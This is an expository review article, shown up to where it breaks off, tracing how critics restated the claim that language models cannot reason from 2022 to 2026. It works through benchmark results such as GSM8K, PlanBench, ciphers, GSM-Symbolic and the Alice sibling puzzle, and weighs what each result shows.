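# How critics restated the claim that language models cannot reason, 2022–2026

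## What critics said was missing, and what chain of thought and reasoning models added

A language model is a neural network (a program made of many simple numerical units) that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. Reasoning here means reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps, each of which follows from what came before. The question of whether neural networks can reason is older than today's language models. For more than a decade, a group of psychologists and computer scientists has held that the networks do not reason and only match new questions to patterns in their training data. From 2022 on, language models began to solve many of the problems that these critics had offered as evidence. The critics, and others who joined them, then restated their claim. They said that the models fail when someone rewords a problem, lengthens it, or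 makes sure that the answer could not have been memorized, or that the models succeed by some method other than reasoning.

### The claim before 2022

In The New Yorker in November 2012, Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, called deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) important work but wrote that such techniques "have no obvious ways of performing logical inferences". He reprinted the passage in a 2018 essay for the magazine Nautilus, *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols*, and said he stood by it. Earlier that year, his *Deep Learning* had concluded that the method "must be supplemented by other techniques" if it was to lead to general intelligence. When OpenAI presented its language model GPT-3, Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist also at New York University, were blunter in *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020): "It learns correlations between words, and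 nothing more." Some of the field's founders partly agreed. In the 2018 interview that prompted the Nautilus essay, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said researchers needed to extend the method to things like reasoning and causality. A comparison from psychology became the usual shorthand for the problem: the networks had the fast, automatic thinking people use to recognize a face but lacked the slow, deliberate thinking they use to do long division.

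Marcus was making a *missing-ingredient claim*, which holds that a kind of AI system lacks one specific ability, and that more scale or training of the same kind will not supply it. A failed test is evidence that the ability is absent now, but much weaker evidence that scaling will not supply it, which was the part Marcus cared about. He wrote in Nautilus that he hated the notion that deep learning alone might reach general intelligence, given "a little more time and a little more data". He proposed that the missing ability was symbol manipulation, meaning operations on variables. For example, a pupil who has learned x = y + 2 can find x for any y, including values that never came up in class.

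Marcus thought neurons could do this. In his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, he looked for ways to build such operations out of neuron-like units, and argued that the networks that succeeded in explaining facts about language were those whose workings mapped onto symbolic machinery. This makes his claim harder to refute than it looks. If a network learned to handle variables properly through training alone, his forecast would be wrong, but a defender could still say that the network had acquired the symbols Marcus asked for.

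### Writing out the steps

Much of the argument after 2021 relied on GSM8K, a set of school math problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) released in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. Human writers wrote the problems, 7,473 for training and 1,319 for testing, and each takes between two and eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and 16 people share them equally. That makes 8 dozen, or 96 cookies, so each person gets 6. The OpenAI team thought a bright middle school student should get every problem right.

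The models of the day did badly, even after training on the collection. Using what they called a naive extrapolation, Cobbe and colleagues estimated that a model would need 10^16 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to solve 80% of the test problems. That is about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3's 175 billion. The same experiments suggested that size was only part of the problem. A model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of the problems when it wrote out a solution first, and 5.2% when trained to give the answer at once.

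A few months later, Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google (2022) got a larger effect without further training, in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. A *chain of thought* is the series of intermediate steps that a language model writes out before its answer. The team put eight worked examples in front of each new question. In the paper's opening illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. After an example that showed only a question and its answer, the model answered 27. After an example that also showed the working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answered 9.

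A language model produces text in small pieces, called tokens, and spends a fixed amount of computation on each. If it has to answer immediately, it must solve the whole problem within that amount. Writing out the steps helps because it gives longer problems more computation and keeps each intermediate result in the text, where the model can use it for the next step.

Wei and colleagues reported these shares of GSM8K problems solved, in percent:

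| Model | Answer at once | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| Codex | 19.7 | 63.1 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| PaLM, 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |

The previous best, 55%, came from a version of GPT-3 that was trained on GSM8K and used a second model to pick the best of many attempts. These scores are now out of date, but their effect on the argument has lasted. PaLM had the same parameters in both columns, and changing the prompt tripled its score. Its earlier failures were therefore partly due to the prompt, and the team concluded that ordinary prompting gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. The last row is evidence for the other side, since small models wrote fluent but illogical chains of thought and scored slightly worse as a result.

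The researchers used LaMDA to test whether the steps themselves helped or just the extra text. The model solved 6.5% of problems with no chain, 6.4% when it wrote a row of dots as long as the needed equation, and 6.1% when it wrote the chain only after the answer. These rates are close, so in this model, at least, the benefit came from steps in words that preceded the answer. The researchers declined to say that the network was "actually 'reasoning'" and left the question open.

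### Training the steps in

A language model can be prompted to write a chain of thought with worked examples or, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), with a bare instruction such as "Let's think step by step". Prompting does not change the network. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained further, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers, without the user having to ask for steps. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first widely known one. During this training, the model attempts many problems, a checker scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make chains like those that scored well more probable. Mathematics and programming suit the method because a program can often check whether an answer is right.

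Reasoning models have advanced far beyond school arithmetic, reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a well-known open problem in geometry, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* That same year, in *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed*, Marcus again quoted his 2012 passage, cited a new review of reasoning failures in such models, and called reasoning "still one of the core issues".

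Reasoning models can be evidence for or against the claim that language models lacked an essential ingredient, depending on what one considers new about them. Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI researcher at Arizona State University and himself a critic, told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models are language models with more specific training: "There is no extra magic." If he is right, much the same kind of training produced problem-solving that critics had thought out of reach, and their forecast looks poor. But he and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute also said that conventional software often guides the strongest systems and checks their output, which is close to the hybrid of neural networks and symbolic methods that Marcus recommended in 2018. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disputed this account of the geometry proof, saying the model reached it through its own chain of thought, without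 a proof-checking program. The evidence on that point comes from OpenAI, which has published a rewritten summary of the chain of thought but not the original.

### Three versions of the claim

"Language models cannot reason" can mean at least three things, and each needs different evidence. Marcus and Davis's 2020 article already contains all of them, so they did not simply appear one after another as models improved.

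The *performance claim* is that models cannot solve a given kind of problem. Marcus and Davis told GPT-3 that someone had dropped clothes off at the dry cleaner's and not yet picked them up, and asked where the clothes were. GPT-3 continued, "I have a lot of clothes." They took this as a failure to keep track of objects. Refuting such a claim requires a model of the same kind that solves many new problems of that sort under a reasonable prompt. A handful of examples is weak evidence for or against it. In *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, a contributor to the forum LessWrong re-ran examples that Marcus had used to show the failures of the earlier GPT-2, and reported that GPT-3 handled all of them well. Marcus and Davis had no access to GPT-3 and relied on a colleague to run a small number of prompts.

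The problems have to be new because of *contamination*, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. A model trained on a question and its solution may reproduce the solution, and its score is then poor evidence of how it would do on a new question. GSM8K is especially exposed because the full collection, including worked solutions, has been on the public web since 2021 and became one of the most popular tests in the field. A high GSM8K score from a later model is weaker evidence against the performance claim than the same score on problems written after that model's training ended.

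The *robustness claim* is that models do solve such problems but fail when the wording, numbers or length change. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) reported lower scores after altering only the numbers in GSM8K problems. In 2025 some of the same Apple researchers made the case from length, using puzzles that could be extended step by step. Marcus and Davis's 2020 article has an early example, in which GPT-3 was given a story about someone who stirs a teaspoon of grape juice into cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead", but when given the same story as a multiple-choice question with a long introduction, it picked the safe mixture. To optimists who say that GPT-3 had the knowledge all along, Marcus and Davis answered that nobody can know in advance which formulation will work, which is a fair reply for anyone who has to rely on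 the system.

Equal accuracy on the original and altered problems would count against the robustness claim, provided that the alteration does not make the problems harder. Longer problems are harder, because they give models and people more chances to make a mistake. Wei and colleagues, for example, asked models to join the last letters of the words in a name, with worked examples that never had more than two words. The largest PaLM was right almost every time on two words, 94.8% of the time on three and 63.0% on four. The model may have applied a procedure to lengths that the examples never showed, but it may equally have learned something short of a procedure, since a person who understood the rule would not get a third of the four-word names wrong. To decide between these readings, the tester has to say beforehand how much accuracy would decline with a real but fallible procedure.

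The last criticism is the *process claim*, that models may give right answers without reasoning. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine she worried that a model could be "right for the wrong reasons". In a 2022 example, LaMDA was asked how many of 36 sunbathing penguins remain after a third go swimming and another third go into a cave. It wrote that 12 went swimming, that 12 went into the cave, and that the answer was 12. The answer is correct, but LaMDA never subtracted anything; it repeated the number it had just written, which happened to match. Such cases were rare on GSM8K, where Wei and colleagues read 50 chains that led to right answers and found only one or two of this sort (the main text and the appendix of their paper give different counts). They warned, though, that lucky correct answers are much more likely on multiple-choice questions.

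High scores cannot refute the process claim, because critics who make it already accept that models score well. Evidence against it has to show that the model uses the steps it writes. An experimenter might alter one step and find that the answer changes to match, or trace inside the network the computation that the written steps describe. Training does not guarantee either result, since a reward for the right answer goes equally to a sound chain and a lucky one. Pavel Izmailov, who worked on Anthropic's first reasoning models, told Quanta Magazine he doubted that reinforcement learning even gives models an incentive to write chains that match their inner workings. If the answer stays the same whatever the experimenter does to the steps, the critic has shown that the written steps do not affect the answer, but not that the network does not reason, because it might do so in some form that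 it does not write down.

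## 2022–2023: Tests with planning problems, changed rules and long multiplication

A better prompt had tripled PaLM's score on school arithmetic, so low scores on such problems were weak evidence that language models lacked an ability needed for reasoning. In 2022 and 2023, four research teams looked for stronger evidence. Each took a task with a fixed procedure and changed something that a person who knew the procedure could handle, such as the names of the actions, the number base, the length of the numbers or the wording of the answer. Most of these are *perturbation tests*, which change a known problem in ways that should not matter to someone who understands it and measure the drop in accuracy. Changing the length of the numbers is the exception, because longer numbers make a problem harder.

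### Planning under ordinary and misleading names

In computer science, planning means finding a series of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), from Kambhampati's group, built the test suite *PlanBench* to measure whether language models could do this. The group complained that earlier claims about planning relied on everyday tasks, where nobody could tell whether a model was planning or retrieving something from its general knowledge.

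Most of their results come from Blocksworld, a standard toy problem in which a hand moves colored blocks between stacks on a table. The hand moves one block at a time and can only lift a block with nothing on top of it. The prompt gives the rules in English, then one solved example and a new problem. A program checks the model's plan, and any plan that reaches the goal counts as correct.

In one problem, a red block sits on a blue one and a yellow block sits on an orange one, and the goal is to have the orange block on the red one. Four actions are enough: lift the yellow block off, put it down, pick up the orange block and stack it on the red one. GPT-4 found a valid plan with six actions because it also unnecessarily took the red block off the blue one. It solved 34.3% of 600 such problems, none with more than five blocks, while InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 6.8%. These results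 were strong evidence for the performance claim for the models of the time. Many of GPT-4's plans failed even when the researchers ignored the rules about when an action is allowed.

The second part of the experiment tested the robustness claim with Mystery Blocksworld, in which picking up a block becomes "attack", putting it down becomes "succumb", and an empty hand becomes "harmony". The prompt still states every rule, so the new names make no difference to planning software. GPT-4's score fell to 4.3%, and to 2% when random strings replaced the names. The team concluded that GPT-4's original successes were "more likely due to pattern matching rather than reasoning".

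People would probably also find the renamed problems harder, since they would have to ignore what "attack" normally means, but that doesn't fully excuse GPT-4, which still did poorly when told what the words stood for. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024), from the same group, reported that GPT-4 solved only 10% of the renamed problems with the translation in the prompt. It could translate well and solve a third of the ordinary problems, but it rarely combined the two skills.

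### Unfamiliar rules and improbable answers

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, altered the rules instead of the names, changing one convention in each of 11 tasks. In one variant, a programming language counted list positions from 1 instead of 0. In another, chess games began with the knights and bishops swapped. The arithmetic variant changed the number base. Base 9 has no digit 9, so the number after 8 is written 10, and 27 + 62 comes to 100 instead of 89. Column addition works as before, except that one carries at nine instead of ten.

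A model might fail such a test only because it had not understood the new rule, so the team checked for that separately. When asked which number comes next in base 9, GPT-4 was right 90% of the time. When told to think step by step, it added two-digit numbers correctly 98.2% of the time in base 10 but 38.6% of the time in base 9. In chess, it could always say where the swapped pieces stood, but its accuracy in judging whether an opening was legal fell from 87.8% to 53.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

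These results support the robustness claim and suggest that the models relied on familiar material. GPT-4 did better in bases 8 (60.2%) and 16 (74.0%), which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11 (56.5%), which are closer to base 10 but rarer in print. It still scored above chance on most of the altered tasks, and models that did well under the usual rules tended to do well under the altered ones. Wu and colleagues therefore did not conclude that GPT-4 was only reciting, and described reasoning and reciting as able to coexist on a continuum.

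The base-9 score also depended heavily on the prompt. With 16 worked examples, GPT-4's score more than doubled to 88.4%, against 99.9% in base 10. The researchers noted that the gains were levelling off and thought it unlikely that any prompt would close the gap, though they conceded that nobody can rule it out. Still, the large increase suggests that the low initial score reflected GPT-4's default behaviour more than a missing ability.

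In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted where language models would fail from how they were trained. They reasoned that a system trained to predict the next word of internet text should do better at common tasks than at rare ones. It should also do better when the correct answer is probable text, and to a lesser extent when the question is, even if a fixed rule determines the answer. Because this version of the robustness claim predicts where models will fail, it is easier to refute than most claims in this debate.

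One of their tasks was the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along in the alphabet. A shift of 13 is an internet convention, over 100 times more common online than a shift of 12, but decoding works the same way for both. Given a sentence shifted by 13, GPT-4 correctly decoded it as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." Given the same sentence shifted by 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The wrong answer has the right number of words, with the comma and "not" in the right places.

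GPT-4's accuracy also depended on how probable the correct answer was as text. It decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely string of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one. When asked to reverse a list of words, it scored 97% if the result was a probable sentence and 53% if it was not. These gaps would be expected from a system that mixes the rule with a guess at what people usually write. Someone who applied the rule letter by letter, or word by word, would have no reason to do so much worse on an unlikely sentence.

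### Longer multiplication

The fourth team, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), studied tasks in which small steps build on one another. In *Faith and Fate*, they represented each problem as a graph of partial results. To multiply 7 by 49, for instance, one works out 7 × 9 = 63, writes 3 and carries 6, then works out 7 × 4 = 28 and adds the 6 to get 34, for a result of 343. Longer numbers make the graph wider and deeper. When asked to multiply two three-digit numbers, ChatGPT was right 55% of the time and GPT-4 59%.

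The team then tested whether more training would supply the ability, something few critics had tried. They trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems up to a certain size. It became almost perfect on new problems of those sizes but failed on larger ones. Training on the written steps as well as the answers gave the same pattern, and a much longer training run, which cost $50,000, did not help either. These results bear directly on the missing-ingredient claim, but only for one model, and the team acknowledged that it could not afford to train it further.

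Their explanation was that the models matched parts of a problem to computations they had seen and joined the pieces together. Problems that the trained GPT-3 solved did contain partial computations that were more frequent in its training data than those in the problems it failed. When the models multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size they had not been trained on, 82.3% of the correct answers came with at least one mistake in the written steps. Dziri and colleagues took this as a sign of memorization. But there are 810,000 such products, and the network may also have worked out part of the answer by a route it did not write down. The team could not check this without access to the models' internal activity. For the process claim, the finding shows only that correct answers often came with wrong steps, not how the models got those answers.

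The paper also gives a mathematical argument that accuracy must fall quickly with length. If each step goes wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* steps are right is (1 − ε)^*n*. An error rate of 1% leaves a 37% chance of success after 100 steps and less than 1% after 500. Where each step depends on the one before, the argument allows for a small probability *c* that a chain which has gone wrong gets back to the right value. With *s*ₙ as the chance of being right after *n* steps,

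*s*ₙ ≤ (1 − ε − *c*) *s*ₙ₋₁ + *c*,

and over a long chain this upper limit approaches *c*/(*c* + ε).

The paper assumes that *c*, the chance that a wrong intermediate result still leads to a right one, is much smaller than ε, the chance of a new error at each step. Accuracy on ever longer problems then approaches a limit close to zero. But *c* need not be small if a model can notice and repair its mistakes. The limit is 50% if *c* equals ε, and 90% if *c* is nine times as large. The conclusion therefore depends on how well a model can correct itself, which the proof does not establish. The paper also notes that the result covers any accurate but fallible way of doing the steps, which would include a careful person with a pencil. GPT-3's failure just beyond the problem sizes it was trained on is better evidence of pattern matching than a gradual decline would be, because its errors there were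 far too frequent to be ordinary slips.

### Approximate retrieval

Kambhampati attributes results of this kind to *approximate retrieval*. He hypothesizes that a language model assembles its answer from stored patterns that resemble the question. Unlike memorization, this process can produce text nobody has written before, so an unfamiliar answer does not refute the hypothesis. Valmeekam and colleagues argued in 2024 that ordinary language models work this way and do impressively on tasks suited to fast, automatic thinking, but that planning "cannot be generally and robustly solved" by approximate retrieval alone.

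The hypothesis predicts that accuracy will depend more on how closely a problem resembles the training text than on how much work it requires. Much of the evidence from 2022 and 2023 fits this prediction. On PlanBench, GPT-4 was not reliably better at problems with short solutions, although it should have been if it were following a procedure and making occasional mistakes. Renaming the actions reduced its score almost to zero, and it could decode a cipher at one shift but not at the next. GPT-3 succeeded at multiplication only on problems within or close to the range it had been trained on.

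The improvement in base 9 is harder to explain by retrieval. There are more than 5,000 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers in that base, so 16 examples could not have supplied the answers, yet GPT-4 got 88.4% right. It must have generalized in some way. If it did so by retrieving the pattern of column addition and adjusting it, the retrieval hypothesis is hard to distinguish from the view that GPT-4 knew how to add and needed a reminder. Almost any score is compatible with the hypothesis unless its defenders say how far a problem can differ from the training text before retrieval should fail.

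### Reasoning models on the same tests

After o1 was released in September 2024, two of the teams tested the hypothesis by giving the new model their old problems. Progress on PlanBench had been slow and uneven until then. The best ordinary language model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the plain Blocksworld problems, and no such model reached 5% on the renamed version, called Mystery. Within a week of the release, Valmeekam and colleagues found that o1-preview solved 97.8% of the plain problems and 52.8% of the Mystery ones. Because the Mystery wording had been public since 2022 and might have been in the training data, they also made a new version with random strings, and o1-preview solved 37.3% of that.

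The researchers called this a "quantum improvement" but stressed how much remained to be done. On 110 larger problems, with 6 to 20 blocks and plans of at least 20 actions, o1-preview's accuracy was 23.63%, even with ordinary names. A constant error rate per action would have produced a smaller drop. Even if every original problem had needed only two actions, the fewest that any of them needed, a model that solved 97.8% of them and erred at the same rate per action would still solve about 64% of problems that needed 40 actions. Something got harder as the problems grew, perhaps choosing the next action. The researchers also noted that the early version of o1 seemed to have a limit on its thinking tokens (the tokens it wrote before answering), which may have held down its scores.

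They also altered 100 problems so that no plan could reach the goal. When the problems used ordinary names, o1-preview correctly identified 27% as impossible and produced a complete plan that could not work for 54%. Earlier models had generally never identified an impossible problem.

The group then added two standards that were not in the 2022 test, cost and guaranteed correctness. Running o1-preview on 100 problems cost $42.12, against $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward, an established planning program, solved all the problems in about a quarter of a second each on a personal computer, and its answers are guaranteed to be correct. The researchers had reason to raise cost now because earlier models, unlike o1, spent no more time on a difficult problem than on an easy one with an answer of the same length. These are good reasons to choose Fast Downward, but they are poor evidence that o1 cannot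 plan, since a system can plan even if it is slow, expensive and sometimes wrong. The results on renamed and longer problems are much better evidence of a limitation.

The paper also changed the scope of the claim by classing o1 as a different kind of system, a "large reasoning model". It described o1 as an approximate reasoner and its predecessors as approximate retrievers. Under this classification, o1's results don't count against the old claim about language models. Whether the classification is justified depends on how different o1 is, and in 2024 the group could only guess how it worked. Kambhampati later said that reasoning models involve no extra magic, which makes the distinction harder to defend.

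*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reported that o1-preview also improved greatly on the ciphers but still did worse when the answer was improbable, as the researchers had predicted. It decoded 92% of messages with the most probable answers and 47% of those with the least probable. The lower figure was close to GPT-4's accuracy on likely sentences. The gap between common and rare versions of a task had nearly disappeared, with o1-preview scoring 100% when it formed acronyms from the first letter of each word and 99.9% when it used the second.

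Scores near 100% can hide differences, so the team made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the letter *i*, o1-preview sorted substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse. In the ciphers, it again did better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12 once the answers were less probable. It also used far more thinking tokens on rare kinds of acronym and cipher than on common ones, even where its accuracy was equal. McCoy and colleagues concluded that training for reasoning can reduce the sensitivity to probability but might not remove it. They suggested adding components that make no probabilistic judgments, such as a module that runs Python code. One author, Shunyu Yao, had joined OpenAI by then, though the team says the project was complete before he joined.

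### Frontier models against planning programs

PlanBench's original problems are now close to easy for some models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) compares a system that works through a formal planning language with models left to plan alone. On four PlanBench collections, including Mystery Blocksworld and a renamed logistics task, Gemini-3-flash averaged about 97% alone, with little variation between collections. But GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6% alone, with large differences between collections, and GPT-5.4 did much worse alone than with the system's help. Contamination could account for part of the high scores, since the benchmark has been public for years.

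Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, avoided much of that problem by generating 360 new tasks in eight areas, from Blocksworld to elevator control. They used a formal planning language and settings from the 2023 International Planning Competition, and revised the paper in 2026 to include Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tasks are far harder than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks and plans of over 1,000 actions in Blocksworld. The models had no tools, and a program checked each plan. For comparison, the researchers gave winners of the competition 30 minutes per task. The numbers of tasks solved were:

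| Model or planning program | Ordinary names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (competition winner) | 234 | 234 |

Corrêa and colleagues wrote that these results overturn the earlier conclusion that language models cannot reliably solve even simple planning tasks, and that the question of whether they can plan "is settling". That seems right as a claim about performance, though the models were not better at every kind of task. Gemini 3.1 Pro was well ahead of Scorpion Maidu in tasks with repetitive patterns, such as making sandwiches for children, but solved only 16 of 45 problems about planetary rovers, while Scorpion Maidu solved 31. Several of the models' plans had more than 200 actions, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729. To get a 200-action plan right half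 the time, a model that cannot recover from its errors would need an error rate below about 0.35% per action. Because these plans include only the successes, they do not measure that rate, but they do show that such models can carry out long chains of actions correctly.

The researchers listed efficiency among the remaining gaps, as Kambhampati's group had done. Scorpion Maidu runs on a single processor core, while the models need clusters of specialized chips and orders of magnitude more energy. The models are also not guaranteed to find a plan or to produce only valid ones, and classical planners keep a decisive lead in finding the shortest plan. Renaming still reduced the number of tasks GPT-5 solved by a quarter. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote many more thinking tokens on the renamed tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536.

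Gemini's reasoning traces, the text it wrote before answering, give another reason to doubt that random strings hide familiar problems. In four of the eight areas, the model regularly identified the well-known problem behind the new names. It recognized Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, from the rules alone. But renaming reduced the number of tasks it solved by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the four areas it recognized and from 141 to 134 in the other four. If its success came from recalling known problems, the drop should have been far larger in the areas it did not recognize, so recognition can't explain much of the result.

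A defender of the approximate retrieval hypothesis could still say that Gemini retrieves a method rather than a particular solution. In Blocksworld it often put every block on the table and then built the goal from scratch, a well-known routine that always works but often wastes moves. Some of its ability surely comes from such routines in the training text. But the 2022 argument was that renaming should hurt pattern matching but not reasoning, and by that standard the 231 tasks Gemini 3.1 Pro solved count as reasoning. The hypothesis also does not explain why GPT-4.1 solved none of the renamed tasks and GPT-5 solved 152, unless training for reasoning changed how a model uses its stored patterns. It better explains the results on ciphers, where o1-preview still leaned toward probable answers. In 2024 researchers applied the same method of altering familiar problems to school mathematics,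 while Kambhampati went on to question whether reasoning traces should be read as reasoning.

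## 2024: Tests that reword school mathematics problems

By 2024 the strongest language models solved about 95% of the school problems in GSM8K, up from PaLM's 57% two years earlier, but contamination could account for part of that score. In October 2024 Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple rewrote the questions to try to find out how much. They reported that most models did worse when the names and numbers changed, and far worse when a question contained one extra clause that didn't affect the answer. These results supported the robustness claim, and the team took them to suggest the process claim as well, that the models were not really reasoning.

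Later analyses found a reliable effect of changing names and numbers in only a minority of the models, most of them small. The effect of adding the extra clause was far too large to be chance, and the dispute is over how a sensible reader would interpret the clause.

### Fifty versions of each question

The team picked 100 questions from the GSM8K test set and turned each into a template, with variables in place of names and numbers. In one original question, a collection of 62 toys contains 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and an unknown number of bouncy balls. The answer is 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14. In the template, every amount became a variable with a range of allowed values, and a condition made the amounts add up to the total. Other templates needed divisibility conditions so that the answer would be a whole number.

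The team filled in each template 50 times to get 5,000 questions, which it treated as 50 tests of 100 questions each. The tests differ only in names and numbers, so someone who understands the questions should do about equally well on every test. The team gave this collection, called GSM-Symbolic, to 25 models. Of these, 21 were open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and the other four were OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview. In every prompt, the team included eight worked examples and asked for a chain of thought.

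Each model's scores varied across the 50 tests, with a gap between best and worst of more than 12 percentage points for Gemma2-9B, an open Google model, and around 15 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was toward the high end of the scores on the new versions. Gemma2-9B solved 87% of the original questions and averaged 79.1% on the new versions. GPT-4o hardly changed, at 95% and 94.9%.

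The team then changed names and numbers separately. With only the names changed, scores still varied, but the average stayed close to the original score. Changing the numbers lowered the average, and changing both lowered it further. Memorization would produce this pattern, because a memorized answer is still right when only the names change but wrong once the numbers change. Harder arithmetic would also produce it. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation.

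### Longer questions and irrelevant clauses

In a second experiment, the team made questions harder by adding clauses. One GSM-Symbolic question asks for the cost of a 60-minute phone call at $0.60 a minute, falling to $0.50 after 10 minutes. The answer is $31. A longer version lowers the price again, to $0.30, after 25 minutes, which brings the cost to $24. The longest also gives a 25% discount on bills over $10, which makes the answer $18.

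The third experiment added clauses that contain a number but don't affect the answer. The team called this dataset GSM-NoOp, after the programming term for an instruction that does nothing. In its best-known problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Both o1-mini and the much smaller Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

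The appendix gives these average scores, in percent:

| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | One clause added | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9B, instruction-tuned | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
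| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Adding an irrelevant clause to the problems lowered every model's accuracy. Phi-3-mini had the largest fall, over 65 points, and o1-preview, which was hardly affected by the longer questions, still lost about 15 points. In one problem that o1-preview got wrong, Liam buys erasers, notebooks and paper, and the question asks what he should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The correct answer is $291, but the model took 10% off and answered $261.90.

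From these results the team hypothesized that "current LLMs are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead try to replicate reasoning steps from their training data. They defined logical reasoning as the process of using logical steps to reach a novel goal. But their experiments measured only answers, so the inference from models' lack of robustness to their lack of logical reasoning depends on there being no better explanation for the wrong answers.

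The results for added clauses only weakly support the team's hypothesis. The team argued that accuracy fell faster than the number of steps grew. Gemma2-9B kept 86% of its accuracy when one clause was added and only 61% of the remainder when a second was added, whereas a constant error rate per clause would have reduced accuracy by the same proportion each time. But a clause is not the same as a step, as the team acknowledged in a footnote. In the phone question, the first added clause raises the number of arithmetic operations from four to seven. The drop also nearly disappears in the stronger models, which is a problem for a hypothesis about language models in general.

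Mirzadeh and colleagues also concluded that more training data was unlikely to help models reason. They trained Phi-3.5-mini on 10,000 questions with one added clause, made from 50 separate templates. It improved slightly on new questions of this kind and got worse on those with two added clauses. Their conclusion is a small-scale version of the missing-ingredient claim, but it rests on one model with 3.8 billion parameters, and larger and differently trained models in the table above do much better on the same questions.

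The strongest evidence for a deeper problem came from changing the worked examples in the prompt. In one test, the team replaced them with eight solved versions of the question the model was about to get, differing only in the numbers and the irrelevant clause. Llama3-8B and Phi-3 did no better. This result is also odd for the pattern-matching account, since a model that copies patterns had eight examples of the right one. Some weaker models improved a great deal with the same examples, which the team called notable but did not explain.

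### Alice's brother

In June 2024, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024), in *Alice in Wonderland*, had already reported much larger swings on one short puzzle. Alice has some brothers and some sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, since Alice is his sister too. The team wrote four versions with no number above seven. GPT-4 was right almost every time when Alice had four brothers and one sister, and almost never when she had four sisters and one brother. Chance can't explain that. Over the 60 attempts the team made at each version, the score of a model that was right half the time would typically stray by only six or seven points. Averaged over all four versions, GPT-4o was right 65% of the time and Claude 3 Opus 43%, while most models were below 20%. (These averages include a prompt that forbade the models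 to write any working.)

The team also ran control questions about the same family, such as how many siblings Alice has or how many girls there are in total. Almost all models got these right in every version, so neither the arithmetic nor the vocabulary of family relations was the obstacle. Adding the sentence "Alice is female", which the word "she" already implied, raised the average scores, but the swings between versions remained. This is better evidence for the robustness claim than the new numbers in GSM-Symbolic, because the swings are huge even though the numbers in the puzzle are tiny. Nezhurina and colleagues also drew more careful conclusions. When the larger models were right, their written reasoning was mostly right too, and the team explicitly described reasoning as fragile rather than entirely absent. They also found strong swings in o1-mini and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1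 on versions of the puzzle.

### How much of the variation was chance

Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov reanalysed the GSM-Symbolic results in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025). Their first objection was that some variation between the 50 tests is bound to occur. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of getting any question right. On a test of *n* = 100 questions, the standard deviation of its score (the typical distance from its average) is

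√(*n* · *p* · (1 − *p*)) = √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4 points.

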